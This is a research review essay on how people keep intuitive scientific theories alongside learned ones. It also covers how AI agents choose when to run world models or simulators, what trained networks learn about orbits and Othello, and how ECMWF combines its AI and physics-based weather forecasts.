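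Shtulman and Valcarcel (2011), in *Ghosts of Theories Past*, gave 65 students 200 statements from ten areas of science and mathematics. The statements came in sets of four with the same wording. In one set, the statements were that rocks, numbers, fire and air are composed of matter. This is true of rocks under both the intuitive and the scientific theory, false of numbers under both, true of fire only under the intuitive theory, and true of air only under the scientific one. The students were right about 84% of the time when the theories agreed and 63% when they disagreed. They were also slower in all ten areas when the theories disagreed, though the delay in inheritance and mechanics was small enough to be due to chance.

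A larger 2012 study by the same two researchers used the same method with 150 students. According to Scientific American's *Your Scientific Reasoning Is More Flawed Than You Think*, the students took almost half a second longer to answer when the theories disagreed. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, add that the conflict showed up for 86% of the 50 concepts and in virtually every student. They repeated the test with 104 students and 48 people aged 50 to 87. The older group was just as accurate, but its average delay was 0.69 seconds, against 0.36 for the students. Part of the difference arises because older people answer everything more slowly. As a share of the time each group took when the theories agreed, the delay was about 16% for the older group and 10% for the students.

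The table's accuracy figures and first column of delays come from the 65 students of 2011. The other delays come from Shtulman and Harrington, who counted only correct answers.

| Area | Correct, theories agree | Correct, theories disagree | Delay, students (2011) | Delay, students (2016) | Delay, older adults (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 90% | 74% | 0.60 s | 0.84 s | 2.11 s |
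| Germs | 90% | 69% | 0.26 s | 0.07 s | 0.23 s |
| Inheritance | 78% | 70% | 0.10 s | 0.36 s | 0.12 s |
| Matter | 90% | 61% | 0.40 s | 0.27 s | 0.63 s |
| Physiology | 94% | 71% | 0.52 s | 0.49 s | 0.84 s |
| Astronomy | 83% | 66% | 0.24 s | 0.18 s | 0.29 s |
| Evolution | 72% | 47% | 0.17 s | 0.36 s | 0.96 s |
| Mechanics | 78% | 50% | 0.15 s | 0.10 s | 0.35 s |
| Thermodynamics | 85% | 61% | 0.56 s | 0.52 s | 0.74 s |
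| Waves | 81% | 59% | 0.37 s | 0.46 s | 0.67 s |

Some of these delays are not good evidence that an old theory survives. In evolution and mechanics, the students did no better than chance when the theories conflicted, so many of them may never have learned the scientific theory. With fractions, a student can see that 12/13 is greater than 1/13 just by comparing the top numbers, but to see that 1/13 is greater than 1/30, she has to remember that a larger bottom number makes a smaller fraction. That extra step takes time whether or not she has an old theory to overcome.

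Scientific American reports that the students with the best overall accuracy were especially slow when the theories disagreed. This counts against a possibility the article raises, that people retrieve counterintuitive ideas more slowly simply because they learn them less well. But well-informed people may also hesitate over the wording. The test counts "Being cold can make a person sick" as false, and a student who thinks of hypothermia has a good reason to pause.

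Shtulman and Valcarcel expected a theory to interfere less if people had given it up long ago. Children usually change theories before the age of ten in the first five areas in the table, and later, if at all, in the other five. The 2011 paper reports a longer delay for the later areas, but its figures for the individual areas average 0.38 seconds for the early ones and 0.30 for the later ones. Shtulman and Harrington's students show the same pattern, with 0.41 and 0.32 seconds. The gap in accuracy was slightly smaller in the early areas, but there is no sign in the response times that an old theory fades over time.

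### Biologists, physicists and explanations by purpose

Young children typically deny that plants are alive, because they equate life with movement. Goldberg and Thompson-Schill (2009) asked biology professors, who have had far more practice with the scientific theory, to decide quickly whether things were alive. Shtulman and Valcarcel report that the professors were slower and less accurate with plants than with animals, though the difference was smaller than among undergraduates.

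A slow answer doesn't prove that someone once believed the opposite. A person may take longer to confirm that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is, without ever having doubted it. But adults are slower to say that comets and rivers are not alive than to say that brooms and towels are not alive, which suggests that they still treat movement as a sign of life.

Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013), asked physical scientists at leading American universities whether various explanations were true. Some scientists had to answer quickly, while others could take as long as they liked. Some explanations gave a natural thing a purpose it doesn't have, such as that moss forms around rocks to stop soil erosion. Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted more of these, while remaining highly accurate on control items.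 Overall, the scientists accepted fewer than undergraduates or other adults of their age, but no fewer than humanities scholars did. A long education therefore seems to weaken the habit, and scientific training in particular seems to add nothing further. The most relevant result for bounded agents is that, with less time to think, even experts rely more on a model they would otherwise reject.

Shtulman and Young (2024), in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, point out that many of these experts were working outside their speciality. A biologist who studies reactions inside cells may seldom think about whether plants are alive. Allaire-Duquette, Brault Foisy and colleagues (2021), in *An fMRI study of scientists with a Ph.D. in physics*, avoided this problem by testing 25 physicists on physics as well as biology while scanning their brains. They tested each naive idea with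 some statements where it gives the right answer and others where it misleads. For example, the idea that nearer means warmer is right about a campfire but wrongly implies that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the sun.

The physicists correctly judged 96% of physics statements when the naive idea was right and 81% when it was misleading, and they took 0.64 seconds longer on the misleading ones. On biology statements, their accuracy fell from 90% to 76%, and the delay was 0.27 seconds. Expertise made the physicists more accurate in their own field but did not shorten the delay there.

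Misleading statements also produced more activity in frontal areas that help people suppress a response. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues suggest that the physicists were inhibiting naive ideas that their brains still encode. The scans alone can't establish this, since the same areas may work harder on any difficult question. One of these areas, the anterior cingulate cortex, is associated with detecting conflict. It was more active for misleading statements in biology but not detectably so in physics, although the delay was longer in physics. If both the delay and this activity measure the strength of the old theory, physics should also have shown the larger increase in activity.

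### Alzheimer's patients and children

Studies of people with Alzheimer's disease provide evidence that doesn't depend on small differences in response time. Shtulman and Harrington describe a 2008 study in which Zaitchik and Solomon asked patients what it means to be alive. The patients mentioned movement more often than eating, breathing or growing, and they tended to judge that the sun and wind are alive but flowers and trees are not. Healthy people of the same age gave biological answers. In a 2007 study by Lombrozo, Kelemen and Zaitchik, patients were more willing than healthy older people to accept that rain exists so that plants and animals can drink.

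Researchers usually conclude that the disease weakens patients' ability to suppress an old theory they have had all along. Patients did as well as other people on equally demanding tasks about physical objects, so a general decline in reasoning doesn't explain their answers. But the disease may have destroyed the newer theory without uncovering the old one. Someone who has forgotten the biology she learned can still see that the sun moves and that a tree stays where it is, so she could arrive at the child's theory again even if she hadn't kept it since childhood.

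Children show the conflict soon after they start learning science. Young and Shtulman (2020), in *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*, tested 142 children aged 5 to 12 on statements about life and matter. The children were 18.5 percentage points more accurate on intuitive statements than on counterintuitive ones. A seven-minute tutorial raised accuracy by 9.4 points on the counterintuitive statements it covered. Regardless of age, children did better if they were good at questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. Some of the younger children may not have known the science yet, so their mistakes are weaker evidence of two coexisting theories than adults' mistakes.

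### Attempts to remove the delay

The delay has replicated well. Shtulman and Young cite researchers who found it in subjects including chemistry, geometry and algebra, and they found it again in two experiments of their own. In the first, 100 students judged 480 statements about life and matter and took 0.12 seconds longer to answer correctly when the statement was counterintuitive. Students who saw scientific pictures between the statements, such as force diagrams before statements about weight, were more accurate than the others but no faster.

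In the second experiment, 138 students took a seven-minute tutorial on either life or matter that explained the science and corrected common mistakes. In the subject they had studied, the gap in accuracy between intuitive and counterintuitive statements shrank from 10 percentage points to 4. The delay also shrank, from 0.14 to 0.10 seconds. It shrank by about as much in the subject they had not studied, so the cause was practice with the task. The tutorial changed which answer students chose without helping them resolve the conflict faster.

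### Are the old theories worth keeping?

These experiments make it likely that intuitive theories survive and that people fall back on them when time is short. We would expect this if people keep a low-effort model for quick use, but also if they can't erase what they learned first, even when it only harms them.

Shtulman and Lombrozo, in *Bundles of Contradiction*, argue that old theories survive mainly because they remain useful. A thermostat switches the heating on until the room reaches the chosen temperature, but many people believe it works like a tap, so that turning it up further makes the heat come faster. The tap theory would mislead an engineer repairing the system, but it works well enough for many people running a home. They add that the brain tends to prune connections it doesn't use, so a useless theory should disappear. But people may keep using a theory that doesn't help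 them. Shtulman and Harrington note that phrases such as "sunrise" and "warm coat" reinforce the old theories every day, as does the sight of the sun crossing the sky.

Keeping an old theory can save time overall despite this delay. Suppose a person needs three seconds to answer an everyday question with the scientific theory and one second with the old one. She saves two seconds whenever the old theory is good enough, and overriding it takes an extra 0.4 seconds when it isn't. If she always picks the right theory for the question, keeping the old one saves time overall as long as it is good enough for more than one question in six. The experiments measure the delay from overriding the old theory, but not how much time it saves, how often it is good enough, or the effects of the mistakes people make when they trust it wrongly.

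If people keep old theories because they are useful, they should rely on those theories more where the theories are accurate enough. The existing experiments can't show this, because when the old and new theories give the same answer, a quick response doesn't reveal which one the person used. Some evidence suggests that people choose badly. Shtulman and Lombrozo describe a study in which adults estimated the distances between cities in different countries, and the estimates fitted a flat Earth better than a round one. A flat Earth is an excellent model for a drive to the next town, but these adults seem to have used it for distances where it is no longer accurate.

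A better test would vary how useful the old theory is. Researchers could invent a machine and teach people a simple rule for predicting what it does, then a slower rule that is always right. The simple rule would keep working nine times out of ten for one group, but only half the time for another. If people keep models because they are useful, the simple rule should interfere less over time in the second group, and the first group should earn more, after a deduction for time taken, than people who learned only the accurate rule. If the simple rule interfered equally in both groups, the better explanation would be that people failed to erase it.

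Shtulman and Valcarcel proposed a similar experiment in 2011, in which students would practise on problems that only the scientific theory can solve. None of the studies described above ran it. Shtulman and Young's tutorial came closest, but it taught students more science without making their old theories any less useful in daily life.

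## Experiments on AI systems: when to simulate, and what trained networks contain

In experiments on people, researchers have to infer which model someone used and how much effort it took. With an AI system, they can count every run of a model and decide how heavily to penalize it. In 2017, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues trained a neural network as a selector, which chose which of several models to consult for each problem, and how often, before acting. In more recent experiments, the selector is often a language model, which may not have been trained for this task.

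### An exact simulator that agents used badly

*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave nine vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, the option of simulating an action before taking it. In four tasks the models had to act: cross a frozen lake without falling into a hole, navigate a realistic 3D scene, move objects with a robot arm, and play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. A box pushed into a corner can never come out, so simulating the push first can help an agent avoid making the puzzle unsolvable.

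For these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were exactly right. Four other tests consisted of questions about pictures, and the simulator for those was a video generator, which could make mistakes.

| Model | Used the simulator, agent tasks | Success without it | Success with it | Used the simulator, picture questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 9.7% |
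| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 0.9% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% | 37% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 1.2% |

In the agent tasks, access to the simulator lowered the success rates of six models by 4 to 8 percentage points. The reported rates imply 684 attempts per model, so chance could easily produce a change of 4 points, but probably not Maverick's fall of 8. The simulator made no errors, so any fall not due to chance must come from how the agent decided when to simulate, what to simulate and what to do with the result.

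Agents also had trouble using the simulations they ran. When Qian and colleagues instructed them to simulate every action before taking it, which removed the choice of when to simulate, average success fell further in every task. The researchers sorted the failures by cause with GPT-4o's help. Agents often got stuck in loops, replanning after each simulation without making progress, and some misread the simulation's results. So even when a selector picks the right model, the agent gains nothing if it can't use the result.

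Part of the fall may have a simpler cause. In the published procedure, a simulated move uses up one of a limited number of steps, just as a real move does. An agent that simulates everything makes at most half as many real moves, so even with an exact model it may run out of steps before it reaches the goal.

On the picture questions, five of the nine models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases. This isn't clearly a mistake, because the two Llama models used it for more than a third of the questions and their average accuracy didn't change. The agent tasks are better evidence of poor selection because good information was available there. But GPT-5 was the newest model tested, and Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini to save money, so later models may well do better.

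### When an imagined view is worth drawing

*When and How Much to Imagine* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a simulator is worth running. Each question comes with at least one photograph, and the answer may depend on how the scene would look from another viewpoint, such as after a turn to the left. A world model can generate the scene from that viewpoint, and a vision-language model then answers using both the original and imagined views.

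The vision-language model got 62.0% of the questions right from the photographs alone and 66.6% when it always had imagined views as well. Imagining was unnecessary for 54% of the questions and helpful for 14%. It was sometimes harmful, as when an imagined view left out a white table that mattered to the answer.

A selector that used imagined views only where they led to a correct answer would have scored 75.3%, which is 13.3 points better than never imagining and 8.7 points better than always imagining. Imagining therefore corrects a wrong answer on about 13% of the questions and replaces a correct answer with a wrong one on about 9%. Always imagining gains only 4.6 points over never imagining and takes about 30 times as long to compute.

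No real selector is guaranteed to reach 75.3%, because that would require knowing in advance which answers will be right. The figure also isn't a ceiling for every method, because it assumes a fixed routine for choosing viewpoints. A better choice of viewpoints could lead to correct answers on questions that the routine got wrong both ways.

### A reward for choosing well

Yu and colleagues then trained a selector. It looks at the photograph and the question, and either skips the world model or writes a plan of up to six movements, each a 9-degree turn or a 25-centimetre step forward. Nobody had labelled which questions need imagination, so the selector had to learn from a reward:

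$$r=\mathbf{1}_{\text{correct}}-0.1\,n-0.5\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{wrong skip}}-0.5\,\mathbf{1}_{\text{unreadable}}$$

The selector receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct, and loses 0.1 for each of the $n$ movements in its plan. It also loses 0.5 if it skipped the world model and the answer was wrong, or if its output was unreadable. It makes sixteen attempts at each question, and training makes the above-average ones more likely.

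The penalty for a wrong skip changes what the selector learns. Suppose the chance of a correct answer is 50% from the photograph alone and 70% after a plan of three movements. Without the penalty, the average reward is 0.5 for skipping and $0.7-0.3=0.4$ for imagining, so the selector should skip. The penalty lowers the average reward for skipping to $0.5-0.25=0.25$, so the selector should imagine. When Yu and colleagues removed the penalty, the selector skipped too often, and accuracy with GPT-4o answering fell from 77.3% to 62.7%.

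Without the penalty, the selector may still have been choosing sensibly. Each movement reduces the reward by 0.1, so a three-movement plan is worth making only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points, which it seldom does. This deduction discouraged movement more than the researchers wanted. Adding the penalty corrected this but introduced another distortion. Under the full reward, a one-movement plan is worth making even when it has no effect on the answer, as long as the chance of being right from the photograph is below 80%.

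This may be why the trained selector still called the world model on 92% of questions. It had learned more about how much to imagine than about when to imagine. It used 3.6 imagined views per question, while the fixed method, which always imagines, used 8.9.

The table shows accuracy for four answering models. The small selector is a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, trained using only GPT-4o's answers.

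| Answering model | Never imagines | Always imagines (about 12 calls) | Small selector, untrained (1.8 calls) | Small selector, trained (3.0 calls) | Answering model as its own selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-14B | 59.3% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 69.3% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 69.3% | 71.3% | 77.3% | 69.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74.0% | 77.3% | 72.6% | 80.0% | 79.3% |
| o1 | 74.6% | 77.3% | 79.3% | 80.0% | 85.3% |

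With InternVL3-14B, the trained selector scored 69.3% and the fixed method 66.7%. These percentages are consistent with a test of 150 questions, so the lead would be four questions. The selector did better than the fixed method with all four answering models while making a quarter as many calls, which is more convincing than the small lead with one model. It also kept its advantage with three models it had not trained with. But o1 did best when it chose for itself, with no special training, so a strong model may not need a separate selector.

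With GPT-4.1 as its own selector, a question took 29 seconds on average, including 15 to decide whether and what to imagine and 10 to draw the views. Always imagining took 178 seconds, about six times as long. Answering from the photograph alone took 4 seconds but was about 5 points less accurate than using the selector.

The gains also depended on the simulator and the question. When Yu and colleagues replaced the world model with one that generated less stable scenes, o1's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 77.3%. Imagined views helped most when the answer depended on how the scene would look after a movement. Two views gave nearly all the benefit, and adding many more reduced accuracy.

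### Planning in words

An agent that works through text can also use itself as the simulator. In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained language models to decide at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue an old one or simply act. A plan lists proposed actions and the state the model expects after each. On 11 benchmarks in mathematics, science, data analysis and web search, their 30-billion-parameter model averaged 71.3%. Another model of the same size scored 74.2% but used twice as many tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

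The selector accounts for little of this saving. When Deng and colleagues removed the model's ability to skip planning in a test before the final stage of training, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 65.2%, a change small enough to be chance, and token use rose by 11%. A model trained on the same examples without any plans scored 65.3% and used 22% fewer tokens than the full system. The planning structure may be more useful as a starting point for further training. In a separate comparison of smaller models after 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model with a selector scored 56.2% and used a third fewer tokens than the model without one, which scored 47.6%.

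Reinforcement learning changed how far ahead the 30-billion-parameter model planned much more than how often it planned. Plans became 23% longer on average, while the share of turns with a plan rose only from 84% to 86%. Like Yu and colleagues' selector, the model nearly always simulated and mainly varied how much.

Designers also have to decide how much detail such a simulator should predict. A web page can take thousands of tokens to write out, but a click usually changes only a few elements. Some researchers therefore train models to predict only what changes, according to *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models that predict in text. For comparing possible next clicks, these short descriptions did about as well as predictions of the page's full code, but they got worse fastest as plans grew longer. The less detailed model is therefore valid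 only up to some number of steps, and an agent that had both kinds could choose between them by the length of its plan.

### Sharing computation among competing hypotheses

A selector can also ration computation among models that all take the same effort to run. *DLWM* (Huang and Shan, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about pictures that are blurred, partly hidden or otherwise ambiguous. The system starts with four internal readings of the picture, called latent worlds. At each step, a controller can develop one reading further, drop one, merge two or give the answer. The controller receives a reward for a correct answer, minus 0.05 for every step and 0.10 times the average number of readings it keeps active.

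These readings are competing hypotheses. On a test of easily confused images, a system with four readings was 66.1% accurate, while one with a single reading and the same number of trainable parameters was 61.4% accurate. Eight readings were no more accurate than four. Removing the controller from the four-reading system lowered accuracy to 64.0% and increased memory use by a quarter.

AIXI would keep every reading consistent with the picture. Huang and Shan's controller kept 2.2 readings on average and was more accurate than the version that developed all four to a fixed depth. The controller seems to have dropped mostly poor readings here, though dropping one early can lose the right answer.

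### Testing a network for a law of gravity

In all these systems, the designers gave the agent a simulator or built in separate hypotheses. A single trained network might also contain several models that nobody built in. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for the laws of motion in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions were extremely accurate, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

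Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses, before Newton explained them with a law of gravity that applies to much else. Vafa and colleagues devised an *inductive bias probe* to test whether the network had learned such a law. The probe examines how a network generalises from a few examples, because these generalisations depend on what the network treats as similar.

One of their simpler tests shows how the probe works. A piece starts on the first of five squares in a row and moves left or right or stays put. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right" both leave it on the second square. A network first learns to continue such sequences. The researchers then give each square an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, briefly train a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences, and have it label new ones. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels. If the network keeps track of the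 piece's square, each copy should give "right, right, left" and "right" the same label.

Let $\phi(x)$ be the true state after sequence $x$, here the square, and $\hat m_D(x)$ the label given by a copy trained on the set $D$. The probe measures two quantities:

$$R=\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big],$$

$$S=1-\Pr\big[\hat m_D(x)=\hat m_D(x')\,\big|\,\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big].$$

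$R$ is high if the network responds similarly to sequences that reach the same state, and $S$ is high if it separates sequences that reach different states. The probe needs both because a network that labelled everything 1 would score perfectly on $R$ and fail on $S$. On a scale where 0 means no information and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.48 on $R$ and 0.68 on $S$, although all the moves it predicted were legal.

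For orbits, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are numbers calculated from them. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple learner that receives the true state. The network's copies often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

They also trained the network to predict the force on a planet and searched for the short formula that best fitted its answers. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search gave a different wrong formula for each of five random samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. With the oracle's answers, the same search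 found Newton's law all five times.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it used a different law for each sample. Their result doesn't show that the network contains five models of gravity. All five formulas came from the same trained network, and if its answers follow no simple law, a search for short formulas will find a different poor fit in each random sample. The experiment is strong evidence that the network lacks Newton's law, but it doesn't show what the network contains instead.

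In a smaller test, the researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions and ten true force values, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining positions were poor. The models have surely read Newton's law many times, so part of the difficulty may have been recognising that it applied. All three models are now old, and the test covered only five solar systems.

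### A coarser model of a board game

The results for the board game Othello suggest that a network may learn which moves are legal instead of the true state of the board. After training on lists of moves, networks of five types almost always chose legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board often had the same legal moves as the real one. In the probe, the networks were also more likely to confuse two different boards if the same moves were legal on both.

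A model that keeps only what determines the legal moves is false, but the training task required nothing more. Like the simplified models that Grimm and colleagues studied, it may not work for other purposes. When Vafa and colleagues gave the networks new tasks, such as judging which player had more pieces, networks with better probe scores tended to do better. The correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 across three tasks, but they come from only a few networks.

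The orbit network doesn't contradict Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents competent at many goals, because predicting the next position is only one task.

### Kepler's model or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit network's failure to the form of its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It learned this only roughly, and without reliable distances it could hardly learn a law that depends on distance. Liu and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added some noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

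What these networks learned depended on how many past positions they could see. Liu and colleagues tested this with *linear probes*, which try to calculate a quantity as a weighted sum of a network's internal activity. A score of 1 is perfect. When a network could see 100 past positions, it learned something like Kepler's model, and the probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with a score of 0.998 and the force with about 0.9. When it could see only two, it learned something like Newton's model, and the probes scored 0.999 for the force and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

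The Keplerian network predicted orbits better than the Newtonian one, even though its theory is less fundamental and running time played no part in the comparison. A curve fitted through many points is less sensitive to noise than a force worked out from two. The Keplerian theory holds only in a narrow range of cases, since a spacecraft firing its engine, for example, doesn't follow an ellipse. Liu and colleagues expect a Newtonian network to cope better with unfamiliar situations, but that remains a conjecture.

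A linear probe can show that a network contains information about force, but not that the network would use it on a new task, which is what the inductive bias probe tests. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, so we don't know whether the Newtonian one would pass.

### Do better networks converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances. If each network instead ended up with its own patchwork of shortcuts, two networks trained differently should have little in common internally.

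A *representation* is the list of numbers that a network produces internally for an input. Two networks' lists aren't directly comparable, so researchers compare how close together each network places the same inputs. For example, if both networks place a photo of a cat near a photo of a dog, researchers might check whether both also place those two photos far from a photo of a lorry.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), by Gröger and colleagues, found that some of the evidence came from the way researchers had measured similarity. Larger networks can get higher similarity scores without agreeing more. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains that Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the data to find the score that would arise by chance. After the correction, measures of overall similarity largely stopped rising with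 network size. Agreement about which inputs are nearest neighbours still rose, but the networks did not come to agree on the distances between those neighbours.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that tests of the hypothesis give different results because they use different criteria for similarity. In experiments with dozens of existing networks and thousands of training runs, they found that the training method and objective determine which criteria separately trained networks reliably meet. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet agree on what the networks are supposed to converge to.

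The most relevant test for agents is *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which trained networks to predict how a simulated scene would look after an action, in five environments that included a maze, a pushing task and a rope. The networks had the same design but received their pictures through different vision systems. As training went on, those with transformer-based vision systems came to arrange the same situations in more similar ways. In several cases, a network made by joining layers from two of them with a small adapter could still plan.

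Competence at the same task doesn't seem to be enough to make two networks alike. A network with an older, convolutional vision system planned slightly better in the maze than three of the transformer-based networks, yet its internal arrangement was still the least similar to the others. It was the worst planner in the other four environments, so it might not have been good enough to converge, but the maze result counts against this explanation.

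Even if networks converged fully, each could still contain many models. The hypothesis is about similarity between networks, and two networks could be similar because both contain the same collection of rough and accurate models. They could also represent the same situations as similar but differ in how they predict what happens next, or in how much computation they use.

### Useful plurality and mere inconsistency

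An agent that gives conflicting answers doesn't necessarily have a useful collection of models. An engineer who keeps both Newton's mechanics and general relativity can tell from an object's speed and the strength of gravity when the simpler theory will fail. But the orbit network's formulas varied between random samples of the same kind of solar system, so nothing about a planet's situation indicates which formula to use.

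To be useful, a collection of models needs a selector that has some information about where each model works and how much computation it takes. The same information would help a company that routes its customers' questions among AI models of different sizes. Qian and colleagues' agents had an exact second model but lacked this information. Yu and colleagues' trained selector had a little of it, since it called the simulator for every question about the consequences of an action but for only 79% of questions about another viewpoint.

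Researchers could distinguish an agent with a useful collection of models from one that is merely inconsistent by describing the same situation to it in several ways and varying how scarce computation is. An agent with a useful collection should give nearly the same answer to every description, and it should switch to models that need less computation when computation is scarcer or accuracy matters less. An inconsistent agent's answers will vary with the wording, and it will not choose its models any more sensibly when computation becomes more or less scarce. Huang and Shan ran part of this test on their competing readings. When they cut the computation budget from 10 units to 4, the average number of active readings fell from 2.2 to 1.7, and accuracy on the test of easily confused images fell from 66.1% to 62.8%. This was still above the 60.7% that the system reached with one reading and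 the full budget.

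## Working practice: weather forecasting and AI services

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose how heavily to penalise computation. Weather forecasters and AI companies run models every day and pay for the electricity and hardware, yet they still run several models when they could save money by dropping one.

### Two forecasting systems at one centre

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes global forecasts up to 15 days ahead. Its older system, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), divides the atmosphere into 137 layers, each with grid points about 9 km apart, and steps the equations of physics forward 7.5 minutes at a time. The newer one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), is a neural network trained on decades of past weather. It predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead, then uses that prediction to make the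 next one.

ECMWF began running AIFS alongside IFS in February 2025, at first producing a single forecast per run. In July it added an *ensemble*, a set of 51 forecasts with slight variations (ECMWF, 2025). If ten of them predict a storm in a town, the forecast chance of a storm there is about 20%.

In the July announcement, ECMWF said the learned system ran at over ten times the speed of the physics-based one and used about a thousandth of the energy. Comparisons like this usually leave out the energy used in training. *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) includes it and still estimates that learned models use 21 to 1,273 times less energy over a year. Part of the saving comes from AIFS's coarser grid, which had points about 31 km apart.

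The system that takes less computation is also more accurate for most variables. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports typical error reductions of 5–15% in the medium range. The table compares the two ensembles using results from *AIFS ENS becomes operational* (Lang and Magnusson) and *Hybrid ensemble forecasting combining physics-based and machine-learning predictions through spectral nudging* (Polichtchouk, Lang and colleagues, 2026).

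| Forecast | More accurate | Size of the gap, or lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Wind and temperature in the lower atmosphere | AIFS | Up to two days of extra lead time in the tropics, about half a day elsewhere |
| Temperature 2 m above ground | AIFS | Largest in the first week |
| Daily rain and snow | AIFS | First half of the forecast |
| Track of a tropical cyclone | AIFS | 12–36 hours of extra lead time |
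| Strongest wind in a tropical cyclone | IFS | Too weak by 10–15 knots, against 23–30 for AIFS |
| Wind 10 m above ground | IFS | At all lead times |
| Temperature at the 100 hPa pressure level, high in the atmosphere | IFS | Clearer against ECMWF's own analyses than against balloon measurements |

The wind result is disputed. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) also found the uncorrected IFS ensemble substantially better at every lead time studied, but ECMWF's Technical Advisory Committee judged in October 2025 that AIFS was ahead, especially over Europe. The committee may have meant the single forecasts.

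Running AIFS adds almost nothing to ECMWF's energy bill, but the centre still pays to run IFS, partly because of resolution. AIFS's 31-km grid blurs the strongest winds of a cyclone, and ECMWF called the physics-based system "indispensable" for fine detail and for linking the atmosphere to the oceans and other parts of the Earth system. ECMWF therefore keeps IFS, despite its running costs, because it is reliable for different things than AIFS. The case is good evidence for keeping models with different strengths, but weaker evidence for keeping a less accurate model because it is quick.

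AIFS also can't make a forecast without part of the older system. Every forecast needs an estimate of the current weather, which ECMWF produces by *data assimilation*, correcting a recent short forecast from IFS with new observations. In *Hybrid data assimilation and machine learning* (2025), ECMWF scientist Geer credited more than 75% of a strong AIFS result to this physics-based step, which also produced the network's training data. Clare, Hahner and colleagues reported in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when ECMWF changed the step for its May 2026 upgrade, errors in the first version's near-ground temperature forecasts rose by up to 20%. They had to retrain the network on data from the upgraded system.

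### Combining the two

Polichtchouk and colleagues have tested a hybrid of the two systems. They first make a 15-day forecast with a low-resolution version of AIFS, which takes less than a minute per ensemble member on one graphics chip. Then they run IFS and pull its large-scale patterns towards the learned forecast:

$$\frac{\partial X}{\partial t}=\text{physics}-\frac{X_{\mathrm{IFS}}-X_{\mathrm{AIFS}}}{\tau}.$$

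Here $X$ is the part of the temperature or the air's rotation that varies over distances greater than about 2,000 km, and $\tau$ is 12 hours. Each 7.5-minute step closes about 1% of the gap between the two forecasts. IFS alone forecasts everything smaller. Polichtchouk and colleagues apply no pull in the stratosphere, where learned models aren't consistently better, and they increase it gradually over the first 12 hours because IFS is more accurate on its own at first. The equation thus contains a fixed selector, which uses each model for the scales, heights and hours where it performs best.

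The hybrid predicted winds and temperatures in the lower atmosphere about as well as AIFS. It gained 12–24 hours of lead time on cyclone tracks while keeping storms as strong as in IFS. It was the best of the three systems for wind near the ground, but well behind AIFS for temperature there. Running IFS with the pull took about 9% more computing, so the hybrid improves forecasts but doesn't save money.

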